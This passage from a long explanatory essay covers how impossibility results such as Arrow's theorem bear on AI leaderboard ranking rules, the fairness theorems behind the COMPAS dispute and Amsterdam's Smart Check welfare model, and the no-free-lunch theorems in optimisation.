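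They advise using Black's way out for committees and checking whether the data have enough structure for majority voting to work. If the full ranking is inconsistent, an operator can look for one model that beats every other or, failing that, publish a shortlist in which each model beats every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Forty gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full list.

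Giving up independence may also make a leaderboard harder to rig. Developers can cheat by training a model on the test questions, and Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would need to train on to reach first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate but only 13 under average scores. This is probably because a perfect score on a leaked task counts no more than a narrow win under mean win rate, but can make up for weak results on other tasks when scores are averaged.

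However, the calculation assumes a fixed list of competitors. A developer can also influence a win-rate ranking by entering extra models, much as a party can influence an election by nominating extra candidates.

### What leaderboard operators did

Two well-known leaderboards changed their methods, in opposite directions. MTEB compares models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Zhang and Hardt counted it among the leaderboards that average scores, but Gordienko and colleagues report that by 2025 it was using the Borda count. With that change, MTEB gave up the independence it had when it averaged scores.

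HELM made the opposite change. Its leaderboards for long documents (September 2025) and for Arabic (December 2025, described in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic*) both report mean scores. Arrow's theorem gives no reason to prefer either change.

MTEB's new rule probably came from social choice theory. *Metritocracy* (2025), a paper about choosing smaller sets of benchmarks, traces the use of the Borda count for benchmarks to a 2022 proposal by Colombo and colleagues, who saw it as an approximation to Kemeny's method. This suggests that the field Arrow founded influenced MTEB, but not clearly that his theorem did. The evidence for an influence on HELM is weaker still. Neither announcement mentions Arrow, and by 2024 other researchers had criticised mean win rates as unreliable and easy to game. An operator who sees old models change places whenever a new one is added also has enough reason to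 switch rules without knowing any theorem.

Newer leaderboards also differ in their ranking methods. Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* describes a leaderboard that ranks 27 models by the expected number of points each would score if it played every other model once, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. This method is close to a Borda count.

LMArena shows users two answers, asks which is better, and fits one quality score per model to the votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) raises a problem that more votes would not fix. Suppose 60% of users prefer any of three playful models to any of three cautious ones, the other 40% prefer the reverse, and each group splits evenly over the order within each trio. The playful models then take the top three places, and a user who tries only those misses the models that 40% of users prefer. The paper borrows a remedy from research on electing committees,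 where a large group with similar tastes deserves fair representation in the result. This requirement is not one of Arrow's, and it matters most to people who use a leaderboard to find a model for themselves.

HELM is unlikely to change its method again soon. Its software is now in maintenance mode, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* gives no fixed schedule for new versions.

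## What the fairness impossibility results prove

Demands also conflict when people want one risk score to be fair to two groups in several senses at once. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica checked its predictions in Broward County, Florida, which uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters checked whether each of 7,214 defendants scored in 2013 and 2014 was arrested again within two years, and they counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

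| Defendants | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who were labelled higher risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who were labelled low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffended.

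| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| FNR | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| PPV | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica stressed error rates, reporting that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, a claim about PPV.

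The reporters' data was flawed because they dropped people with less than two years of records only if those people had not reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowers the PPV but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the newsroom's main finding still holds.

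### Chouldechova's identity

Both sides had their arithmetic right. The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings fit together. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of the group that reoffends. Then p × (1 − FNR) of the group reoffends and has the higher-risk label, while (1 − p) × FPR has the label without reoffending. Since PPV is the share of these labels that are right, the ratio of wrong labels to right ones is

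(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates generally have to differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.7 and the FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend, and 350 of them have the label. Those 350 are 70% of everyone with the label, so 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend also have it, a false positive rate of 30%. In the group with a base rate of 30%, 210 of the 300 reoffenders have the label, and so do 90 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 12.9%.

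A designer could set the false positive rate at 12.9% in both groups and keep the PPV at 0.7, but the FNR in the group with the higher base rate would then have to rise from 30% to 70%. The identity allows one exception, when everyone given the label reoffends. PPV is then 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, even if the label misses half of the reoffenders.

In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If we put the Black defendants' base rate into the identity but keep the white defendants' PPV and FNR, the white defendants' FPR rises from 23.5% to 38%. If we do the reverse, the Black defendants' FPR falls from 44.8% to 27%. By this estimate, the difference in base rates accounts for 15 to 17 of the 21 points between the two false positive rates.

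Equal error rates would have created a different disparity. If both groups had had COMPAS's overall false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37%, then 67% of Black defendants labeled higher-risk would have reoffended, compared with 56% of white defendants given that label.

These base rates measure arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together and the conflict is smaller than it appears from the data.

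### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of 0.6, 60% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
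- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The reason comes down to averages. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The balance conditions make x and y the same for both groups, so each group must satisfy

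p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x.

With a base rate of 50%, x equals 1 − y. With a base rate of 30%, x equals three sevenths of 1 − y. Both equations can hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. But if the base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate, although such a score is useless for telling people apart.

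Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result holds for any method of producing the scores. A judge who estimates probabilities without a computer faces the same conflict, so replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not avoid it.

The conflict was known before 2016. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes how researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

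Statistical parity and equalized odds conflict in much the same way. Statistical parity requires that the same share of each group gets the label, and equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates. In a group with base rate p, the share that gets the label is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their shares can match only if 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means that people with and without the outcome are equally likely to get the label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that screens mortgage applicants from two groups, in which 33% and 10% would repay on time. The bank satisfies both criteria by selecting 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each group, which it could do just as well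 by lottery.

A compromise between statistical parity and equalized odds can require only small violations of each, though. Smola and Smola consider the gap between the groups' selection rates plus the larger of the gaps between their error rates. They prove that, for any label, this sum is at least the difference in base rates multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR, a measure of how well the label predicts. For a label as predictive as COMPAS was in Broward County, that minimum is about 3.5 percentage points. The actual sum for COMPAS was about 45 points, so unequal base rates did not force most of this disparity. Reducing it would, however, have made the groups' PPVs differ more.

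### Allowing small differences

The theorem concerns exact equality, which hardly anyone who uses a risk score needs. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allows the rates to differ a little. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 70%, an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 30%. A second group with a base rate of 40% could have a PPV of 65%, an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 27%, so none of these three rates would differ by more than five points between the groups. But if the second group's base rate is 30%, the same PPV and FNR give an FPR of 17%, which is 13 points below the first group's.

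The paper also gives a formula for a related problem, in which the FPR, FNR and overall accuracy must each match between groups to within a tolerance. A group's FPR and FNR can then differ by at most twice the tolerance divided by the difference in base rates. With a tolerance of five points and base rates 20 points apart, this allows three quarters of all combinations of FPR and FNR. With base rates 10 points apart, it allows all of them.

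PPV is harder to handle, so a computer search counted the combinations of rates that satisfied the identity in both groups, for base rates from 1% to 99%. It found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. The totals depend on how finely the search divided up the rates, but the increase shows how much the theorem relies on exact equality.

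They then tried five real datasets, covering Ukrainian exams, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American census survey. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, they used a solver to search for a list of people to select, with 30% of the selections wrong. Each group's FPR, FNR and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group, without any loss of overall PPV. The solver found such a list in 29 of the 32 cases, and in 15 of those it found one at every list length.

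The three failures were a Ukrainian language exam with students grouped by sex, a German exam with students grouped by whether they lived in the city or the countryside, and loan defaults grouped by education. Large differences in base rates made success less likely, but they mattered less when the rates were near 50%. The solver succeeded on the census data on travel times despite a gap of 21 points between racial groups, where base rates ran from 49% to 69%. It failed on the German exam, where the gap was 18 points and the base rates were 9% and 27%.

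The solver had access to everyone's outcome when it chose the lists, which weakens this experiment as evidence. Bell and colleagues argue that a model could in principle make any such selection, even if only by looking people up by number. But a real model has to predict unknown outcomes, and they leave open how to find one that stays within the limits.

COMPAS was well outside those limits in Broward County because the FPR for Black defendants was 1.9 times that for white defendants. But the identity doesn't rule out a compromise. If the white defendants' rates had stayed the same, a PPV of 65%, an FNR of 52.5% and an FPR of 27% for Black defendants would have satisfied all three limits. A higher cutoff for Black defendants would move their rates in this direction, but two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which many people would also consider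 unfair.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly meets the three conditions, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the score must predict nearly perfectly. This is compatible with the later findings, because base rates 10 points apart can count as nearly equal if the tolerance is loose enough. So the theorem matters a lot when base rates are far apart and tolerances are strict, and much less otherwise.

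### Letting behaviour respond

The theorem also takes base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an imperfect classifier will judge them. Complying has a private cost that varies from person to person. People comply if this cost is no more than the value of a favourable decision multiplied by how much complying improves their chance of getting one.

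An institution can then meet both criteria in two steps. It first adds randomness to its decisions so that both groups have the same error rates. Next, it changes what a favourable decision is worth to each group until both comply at the same rate. This makes the base rates equal, so PPV is equal too.

In one example, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive, because members of Y face higher costs across the board. The institution can raise Y's compliance to 50% by attaching a reward to favourable decisions for Y and none for X. This makes the statistics equal, but the same decision then has different consequences for the two groups.

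Unequal rewards are not always necessary. In another example, X's costs vary more widely than Y's, and giving everybody the same sufficiently large reward brings both groups to 84%. In a third, the only equal incentive that works is a penalty for complying, which lowers both groups to 16%. Penn and Patty limit their model to situations where people can anticipate the classifier and respond, such as tax compliance and eligibility for benefits. The model does not apply to a medical diagnosis or a criminal record, which nobody can change in response to a reward.

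### Longer lists of criteria

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can both be consistent and settle whether a model is fair if the two groups' data differ at all. Each criterion in their main theorem compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. Two groups can have the same average income, for example, and still differ in how many people are very poor. Adding a criterion for that leaves other differences, and after any finite number of criteria there is always another that the groups fail.

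Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether three particular criteria can hold together, whereas Smola and Smola ask whether satisfying a list of criteria is enough to certify fairness. Their answer is no, even when base rates are equal. They also recover the older theorem by letting the lists become infinite. If base rates differ, a calibrated score must be perfect to satisfy a list long enough to guarantee that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in each group.

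The theorem sets a very high standard for fairness, however, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential source of unfairness. The criterion that fails may be one that nobody cares about, and the remaining difference may be tiny. When the researchers chose the most informative criteria for the COMPAS data, the difference left after two criteria was too small to measure. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but it doesn't show that a model that passes sensible checks is seriously unfair.

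### Choosing a criterion

None of these proofs shows which criterion to give up. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to handle the conflict. Penn and Patty add that the statistical criteria do not define whose errors matter or how much harm each error does. To choose between the criteria, we have to know what happens to people after they get a label.

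Suppose that a higher-risk label adds 100 days in jail. Applying one of Chouldechova's formulas to the Broward figures shows that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend an average of 21 more days in jail than white defendants. This is a strong reason to care about false positive rates. But if the label instead brings help, such as drug treatment or a job programme, the people it wrongly misses lose out, and false negative rates matter more.

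Calibration also has a moral justification. If the same score means a 67% risk for one group and a 56% risk for another, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat people with that score differently because of their race. Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument, but they also explain that balance is appealing because people who do not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than similar people in another group.

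*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that developers should keep conflicting measures instead of choosing one, because each measure represents a moral view that some people hold, and dropping it leaves those people unrepresented. This seems right for an audit, which can report every rate and let readers judge. It is less helpful to a court, which has to set a cutoff before it can label anyone. Dai and Xiao suggest defining how much inconsistency is acceptable, but a court still needs a moral reason to tolerate a ten-point gap in one rate and only a two-point gap in another.

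## What builders and regulators of scoring systems did about the fairness results

Like courts, everyone who builds or regulates a scoring system has to choose which rates should match between groups, even if they do so only by default. If the fairness results changed practice, signs of it should appear in the software that checks models, the habits of the teams that build them, or the law.

### Toolkits that leave the choice to the user

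Free software for checking a model's fairness became widely available in 2018. The University of Chicago released Aequitas that May, less than two years after the proofs. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) cites both Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues on the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

The developers of Aequitas advise users to compare false positives if selection hurts people, as a fine does, and false negatives if it helps them, as housing assistance does. For a harmful use, users can still choose either measure from the COMPAS dispute. They can compare false positive rates, as ProPublica did, or the share of selected people who were selected wrongly (1 − PPV), which fits Northpointe's defence. Users choose between the two by answering a further question in the Aequitas flowchart, the "fairness tree", about whose risk of a mistake matters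 most.

IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), offers 77 measures. O'Reilly's *Understanding and Measuring Bias with AIF 360* recommends using several and choosing them with experts and stakeholders, and IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* says the choice may be confusing. Users narrow it by deciding which of two worldviews they hold. Suppose two groups have different average scores on a university entrance exam. Someone who holds the "what you see is what you get" view believes the scores reflect a real difference in ability, while someone who holds the "we're all equal" view believes they reflect a flaw in the exam or in society.

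These worldviews come from *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, a 2016 paper by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, which argued that methods suited to one view fail under the other. So a central question in AIF360 does come from an impossibility result, but not one of those that explained the COMPAS dispute.

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, has the plainest warning. Its *Fairness in Machine Learning* says that demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) and equalized odds sometimes cannot both hold. Without citing a theorem, the passage traces the conflict to different understandings of fairness and concludes that "there is no mathematical approach to solve the conflict".

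Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives reasons for and against each measure it covers. For example, equalized odds may suit a case where the historical data are sound and both kinds of error matter about equally, while demographic parity may suit one where the data are known to be biased. The guide doesn't cover calibration or PPV, so its readers learn that fairness measures can conflict, but not that these two can conflict with equal error rates, which is the result that made the theorems famous.

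### Teams in industry

Studies of working teams suggest that many have trouble before they weigh fairness measures against each other. In 2019 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267. Practitioners often looked for the source of a problem in their training data, while researchers mostly offered ways to correct models.

Michael Madaio and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, and published the results in 2022. The teams struggled to choose performance measures, decide which groups to compare, and find data on those groups. Business pressure also led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

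Practitioners may have known about the theorems, but a team can see the conflict in its own system only if it can calculate at least two of the conflicting rates for each group. A company that doesn't record its users' race can't calculate any of them by race.

### The law on hiring

American employment law had settled on a measure decades earlier. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group is evidence of adverse impact. The rule tests for statistical parity, with a tolerance. Measuring statistical parity does not require knowing who would have done the job well, which Bargh and colleagues say is why so many legal and professional frameworks use it. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on it.

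*Group Fairness Metrics* points out that even a perfect classifier violates statistical parity when base rates differ. If 50% of one group and 30% of another would do a job well, a perfect hiring test selects the second group at 60% of the rate for the first and fails the four-fifths rule.

An employer whose test fails the rule can still defend it by showing that it predicts job performance, and the applicant can reply that another test would work as well with less adverse impact. The 1978 guidelines also called for studies, where feasible, of whether a group's lower scores correspond to lower performance, which is close to checking calibration. So employment law never required equal selection and accurate prediction at once. It used unequal selection rates to decide when an employer must justify a test, and accepted accurate prediction as the justification.

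Toolkits have adopted the 80% threshold without the legal defence that accompanies it. Saleiro and colleagues use 80% as an example of a tolerance for any measure, including false positive rates. Fairlearn's developers strongly object to this practice. They argue that the rule has no validity outside federal employment law, and that even there it provides only initial evidence of discrimination.

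New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Auditors compare groups by sex, race, and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software produces scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require error rates, so an employer can comply without having to choose between conflicting fairness criteria. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from 18. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

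The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, does not specify a fairness measure. Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination and take suitable steps against them. Where appropriate, their instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. A provider could meet these requirements with any of the competing measures, or with several.

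US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking test can be unlawful because of its results. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Job applicants can still bring these claims themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which an executive order cannot repeal. The stated reason for the order was that the doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing, an argument that long predates the theorems.

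### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is an unusually well-documented case of a public body that deliberately chose one fairness measure and then tested it on real people. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

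The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The calculations behind it are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. By the city's figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, so it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It therefore chose to equalise across groups the number of people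 wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

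The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others. The city rejected the last measure because it concerned the efficiency of the model's predictions more than harm to vulnerable groups.

We can trace this choice partway back to the theorems. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) reproduces the fairness tree from Aequitas, and one of the branches for harmful uses ends at the measure that Smart Check used. But the handbook came out in May 2022, the month the team first ran the model, so the team may not have taken the measure from it. The handbook also seems to miss the theorems' main point. The formula it gives for equalized odds, true positives divided by all positive predictions, is the formula for PPV, the measure that conflicts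 with equalized odds.

In the first tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This made the groups' base rates more alike in the training data, but not among real applicants. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had not tried to correct the gap between full-time parents and other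 applicants, and that gap grew.

In mid-2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

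### Why the city stopped

The theorems had little to do with the failure. Lighthouse Reports calls a trade-off between fairness measures "mathematically guaranteed", meaning that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Chouldechova proved less than this. Her identity rules out only exact equality, so several gaps can still shrink together.

The city's measure is also easier to combine with others. Suppose the model had flagged 35% of each group and been wrong about 40% of the people it flagged. It would have wrongly flagged 14% of each group, so three of the four measures in the table would be equal for the two groups, whatever the base rates. With base rates of 47% for Dutch applications and 60% for non-Dutch ones, the model would find 45% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation and only 35% of the non-Dutch ones, and the false positive rates would be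 26% and 35%. A city that cares mainly about how it distributes needless investigations might accept those differences. In any case, a conflict between measures can't explain why the model failed the one measure the city had chosen.

A better explanation is that the training data differed from the pilot. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports thinks this difference made the cutoff too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. It finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

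Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in thirteen.

Politics then determined how the city responded to the disappointing result. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure. The city went back to its caseworkers, who were known to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot.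 Bias was therefore a weak reason to prefer the old process, but the model's failure to find more of the right cases was probably reason enough to stop.

Others had objected to the project from the start, for reasons that do not depend on a theorem. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates called for it to end, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off.

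### When corrections after training help

Smart Check's team changed the training data. Another common remedy is to keep the model unchanged and set a separate cutoff for each group. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested Fairlearn's tool for this, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations using seven sources of data, including criminal records, law school admissions, loans and medical care. Each evaluation used two or three models, for a total of 21 cases.

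Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of positive predictions. The correction reduced the gap in nine of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points, and increased it in three of the four cases where it began below 5 points. The gap fell from 35 points to 3 in one law school model, and rose from 0.9 to 3.1 in a model of farm loans that compared types of business.

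The evidence that corrections help with large gaps is stronger than the first count suggests. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a prediction about a single person could determine the gap. When Narla dropped groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The one failure, on school mathematics grades, disappeared when Narla chose the cutoffs using records the model had not been trained on.

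The evidence of harm is weaker. The three increases ranged from about 0.1 to 2.2 points, and the two larger ones came from the same farm loans.

A correction can also close a gap without helping anyone. One consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the rates were nearly equal, but only because the model now predicted that about 40% of each group would default. It had previously predicted less than 4%, and the true rate was 20%. Part of this change came from the tool's different definition of accuracy, and Narla did not separate that effect from the effect of the fairness constraint.

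Narla cites Chouldechova's result as a reason to report several measures. But Narla applied the two fairness constraints in separate runs and mostly reports each one's effect on its own measure, so the study doesn't show one gap growing as another shrinks. Narla also recommends monitoring models after launch, but tried this only on simulated changes. Amsterdam's pilot is a real example of why monitoring is needed.

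Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to use different cutoffs on hiring tests because of race or sex, which rules out separate cutoffs for many of the employment decisions that the four-fifths rule covers.

### Changed disclosure, or the work of journalists

The theorems seem to have changed what developers of fairness toolkits tell their users. Developers kept building tools to measure and reduce disparities, but they began to explain that some measures conflict and that somebody has to choose between them. The link to the theorems is clearest for Aequitas, because its creators cite them. The theorems had no apparent effect on law. The four-fifths rule is older than the proofs, Local Law 144 prescribes one measure, and the AI Act leaves the choice open.

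Amsterdam's staff recorded which fairness measure they rejected and why. But the public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, reported only that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did, without naming a measure.

A sceptic could argue that ProPublica's reporting, not the theorems, caused all of these changes. The dates give this some support. In July 2016, two months before Kleinberg and colleagues posted their proof, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores to warn judges that some studies have questioned whether the scores class too many minority offenders as high risk. Researchers had also proposed many measures of fairness by then, so toolkits would probably have offered a wide choice of them without the theorems.

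The reporting can explain the menu and the warnings, but not Fairlearn's statement that mathematics cannot resolve the conflict. The proofs show that better data cannot fully remove all the disparities while base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Without the proofs, a developer could respond to reporting on one disparity by promising that better data would remove it and all the others.

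## The no-free-lunch theorems in optimisation and machine learning

The no-free-lunch theorems assume that every possible problem counts equally. This is a stranger condition than the one for the fairness results, which matter only when base rates differ, and anyone with the data can check that. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, about search, in a 1995 report and a 1997 article. By then Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer had already proved similar results about machine learning.

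### The theorem for search

Suppose an engineer wants the best setting for a machine and can test one setting at a time. The objective function gives each setting a value, such as the machine's hourly output. A black-box search method picks the next setting using only the values found so far, without the function's formula or slope. Wolpert and Macready proved that all such methods perform equally well on average across all possible objective functions on a fixed, finite set of settings. The result applies to methods that never test the same setting twice, and it requires a measure of performance that depends only on the values they find.

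An example with three settings, a, b and c, shows why. Each objective function gives every setting a value of 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions. One method always tests a, then b, then c. Another tests c first and uses its value to choose the order of the other two. It tests a and then b if the value is 1, and b and then a if it is 0.

| Values at a, b, c | Found by the fixed method | Found by the adaptive method |
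|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same eight lists in a different order, so any score we calculate from the lists has the same average for both methods. For example, each method finds a 1 within two tests on six of the eight functions.

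The general proof works the same way. If we know the method and the list of values it found, we can reconstruct the function. The method always starts at the same setting, so the first value on the list belongs there. That value determines which setting comes next, so we know where the second value belongs, and so on to the end. Each list therefore comes from exactly one function. Since there are as many functions as lists, every method produces every list exactly once.

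It follows that no method beats random search on average, and that moving towards high values works no better than moving away from them. As Joseph Culberson explained, if every function is equally likely, the value at each untested setting is like a fresh coin toss, so earlier results contain no information about it.

### Closure under permutation

Nobody needs to optimise every possible function, so it matters whether the theorem also holds for smaller sets. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all methods have the same average performance on a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its settings always gives another function in the set. Later versions of the theorem allow some functions to be more likely than others. All methods then perform equally on average only if functions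 that are shuffles of each other are equally likely.

The three functions in the table with a single 1 form a closed set. Each method finds the 1 in one test for one function, two for another and three for the third, an average of two. But suppose the engineer knows that the 1 is never at c. The fixed method then needs one or two tests, an average of 1.5, while the adaptive method, which tests c first, needs two or three, an average of 2.5.

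Real problems seem to fail the condition in much the same way. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, gives several examples, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. In this problem, the settings are tours and the values are their lengths. In McDermott's example with six cities, the shortest tour visits them in the order 1 to 6 and has length 6, while the longest has length 32. Swapping any two neighbouring cities in the shortest tour gives one of six other tours, each of length 8.

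If travelling salesman problems were closed under permutation, there would be another map on which the shortest and longest tours swap lengths and every other tour keeps its length. On that map, the tour from 1 to 6 would have length 32, and the lengths of its six neighbours would add up to 48. But each neighbour keeps four of the tour's six roads, and each road appears in four of the neighbours. If no distance is negative, the neighbours' lengths must therefore add up to at least 4 × 32 = 128. No such map exists, so the theorem does not apply to these problems.

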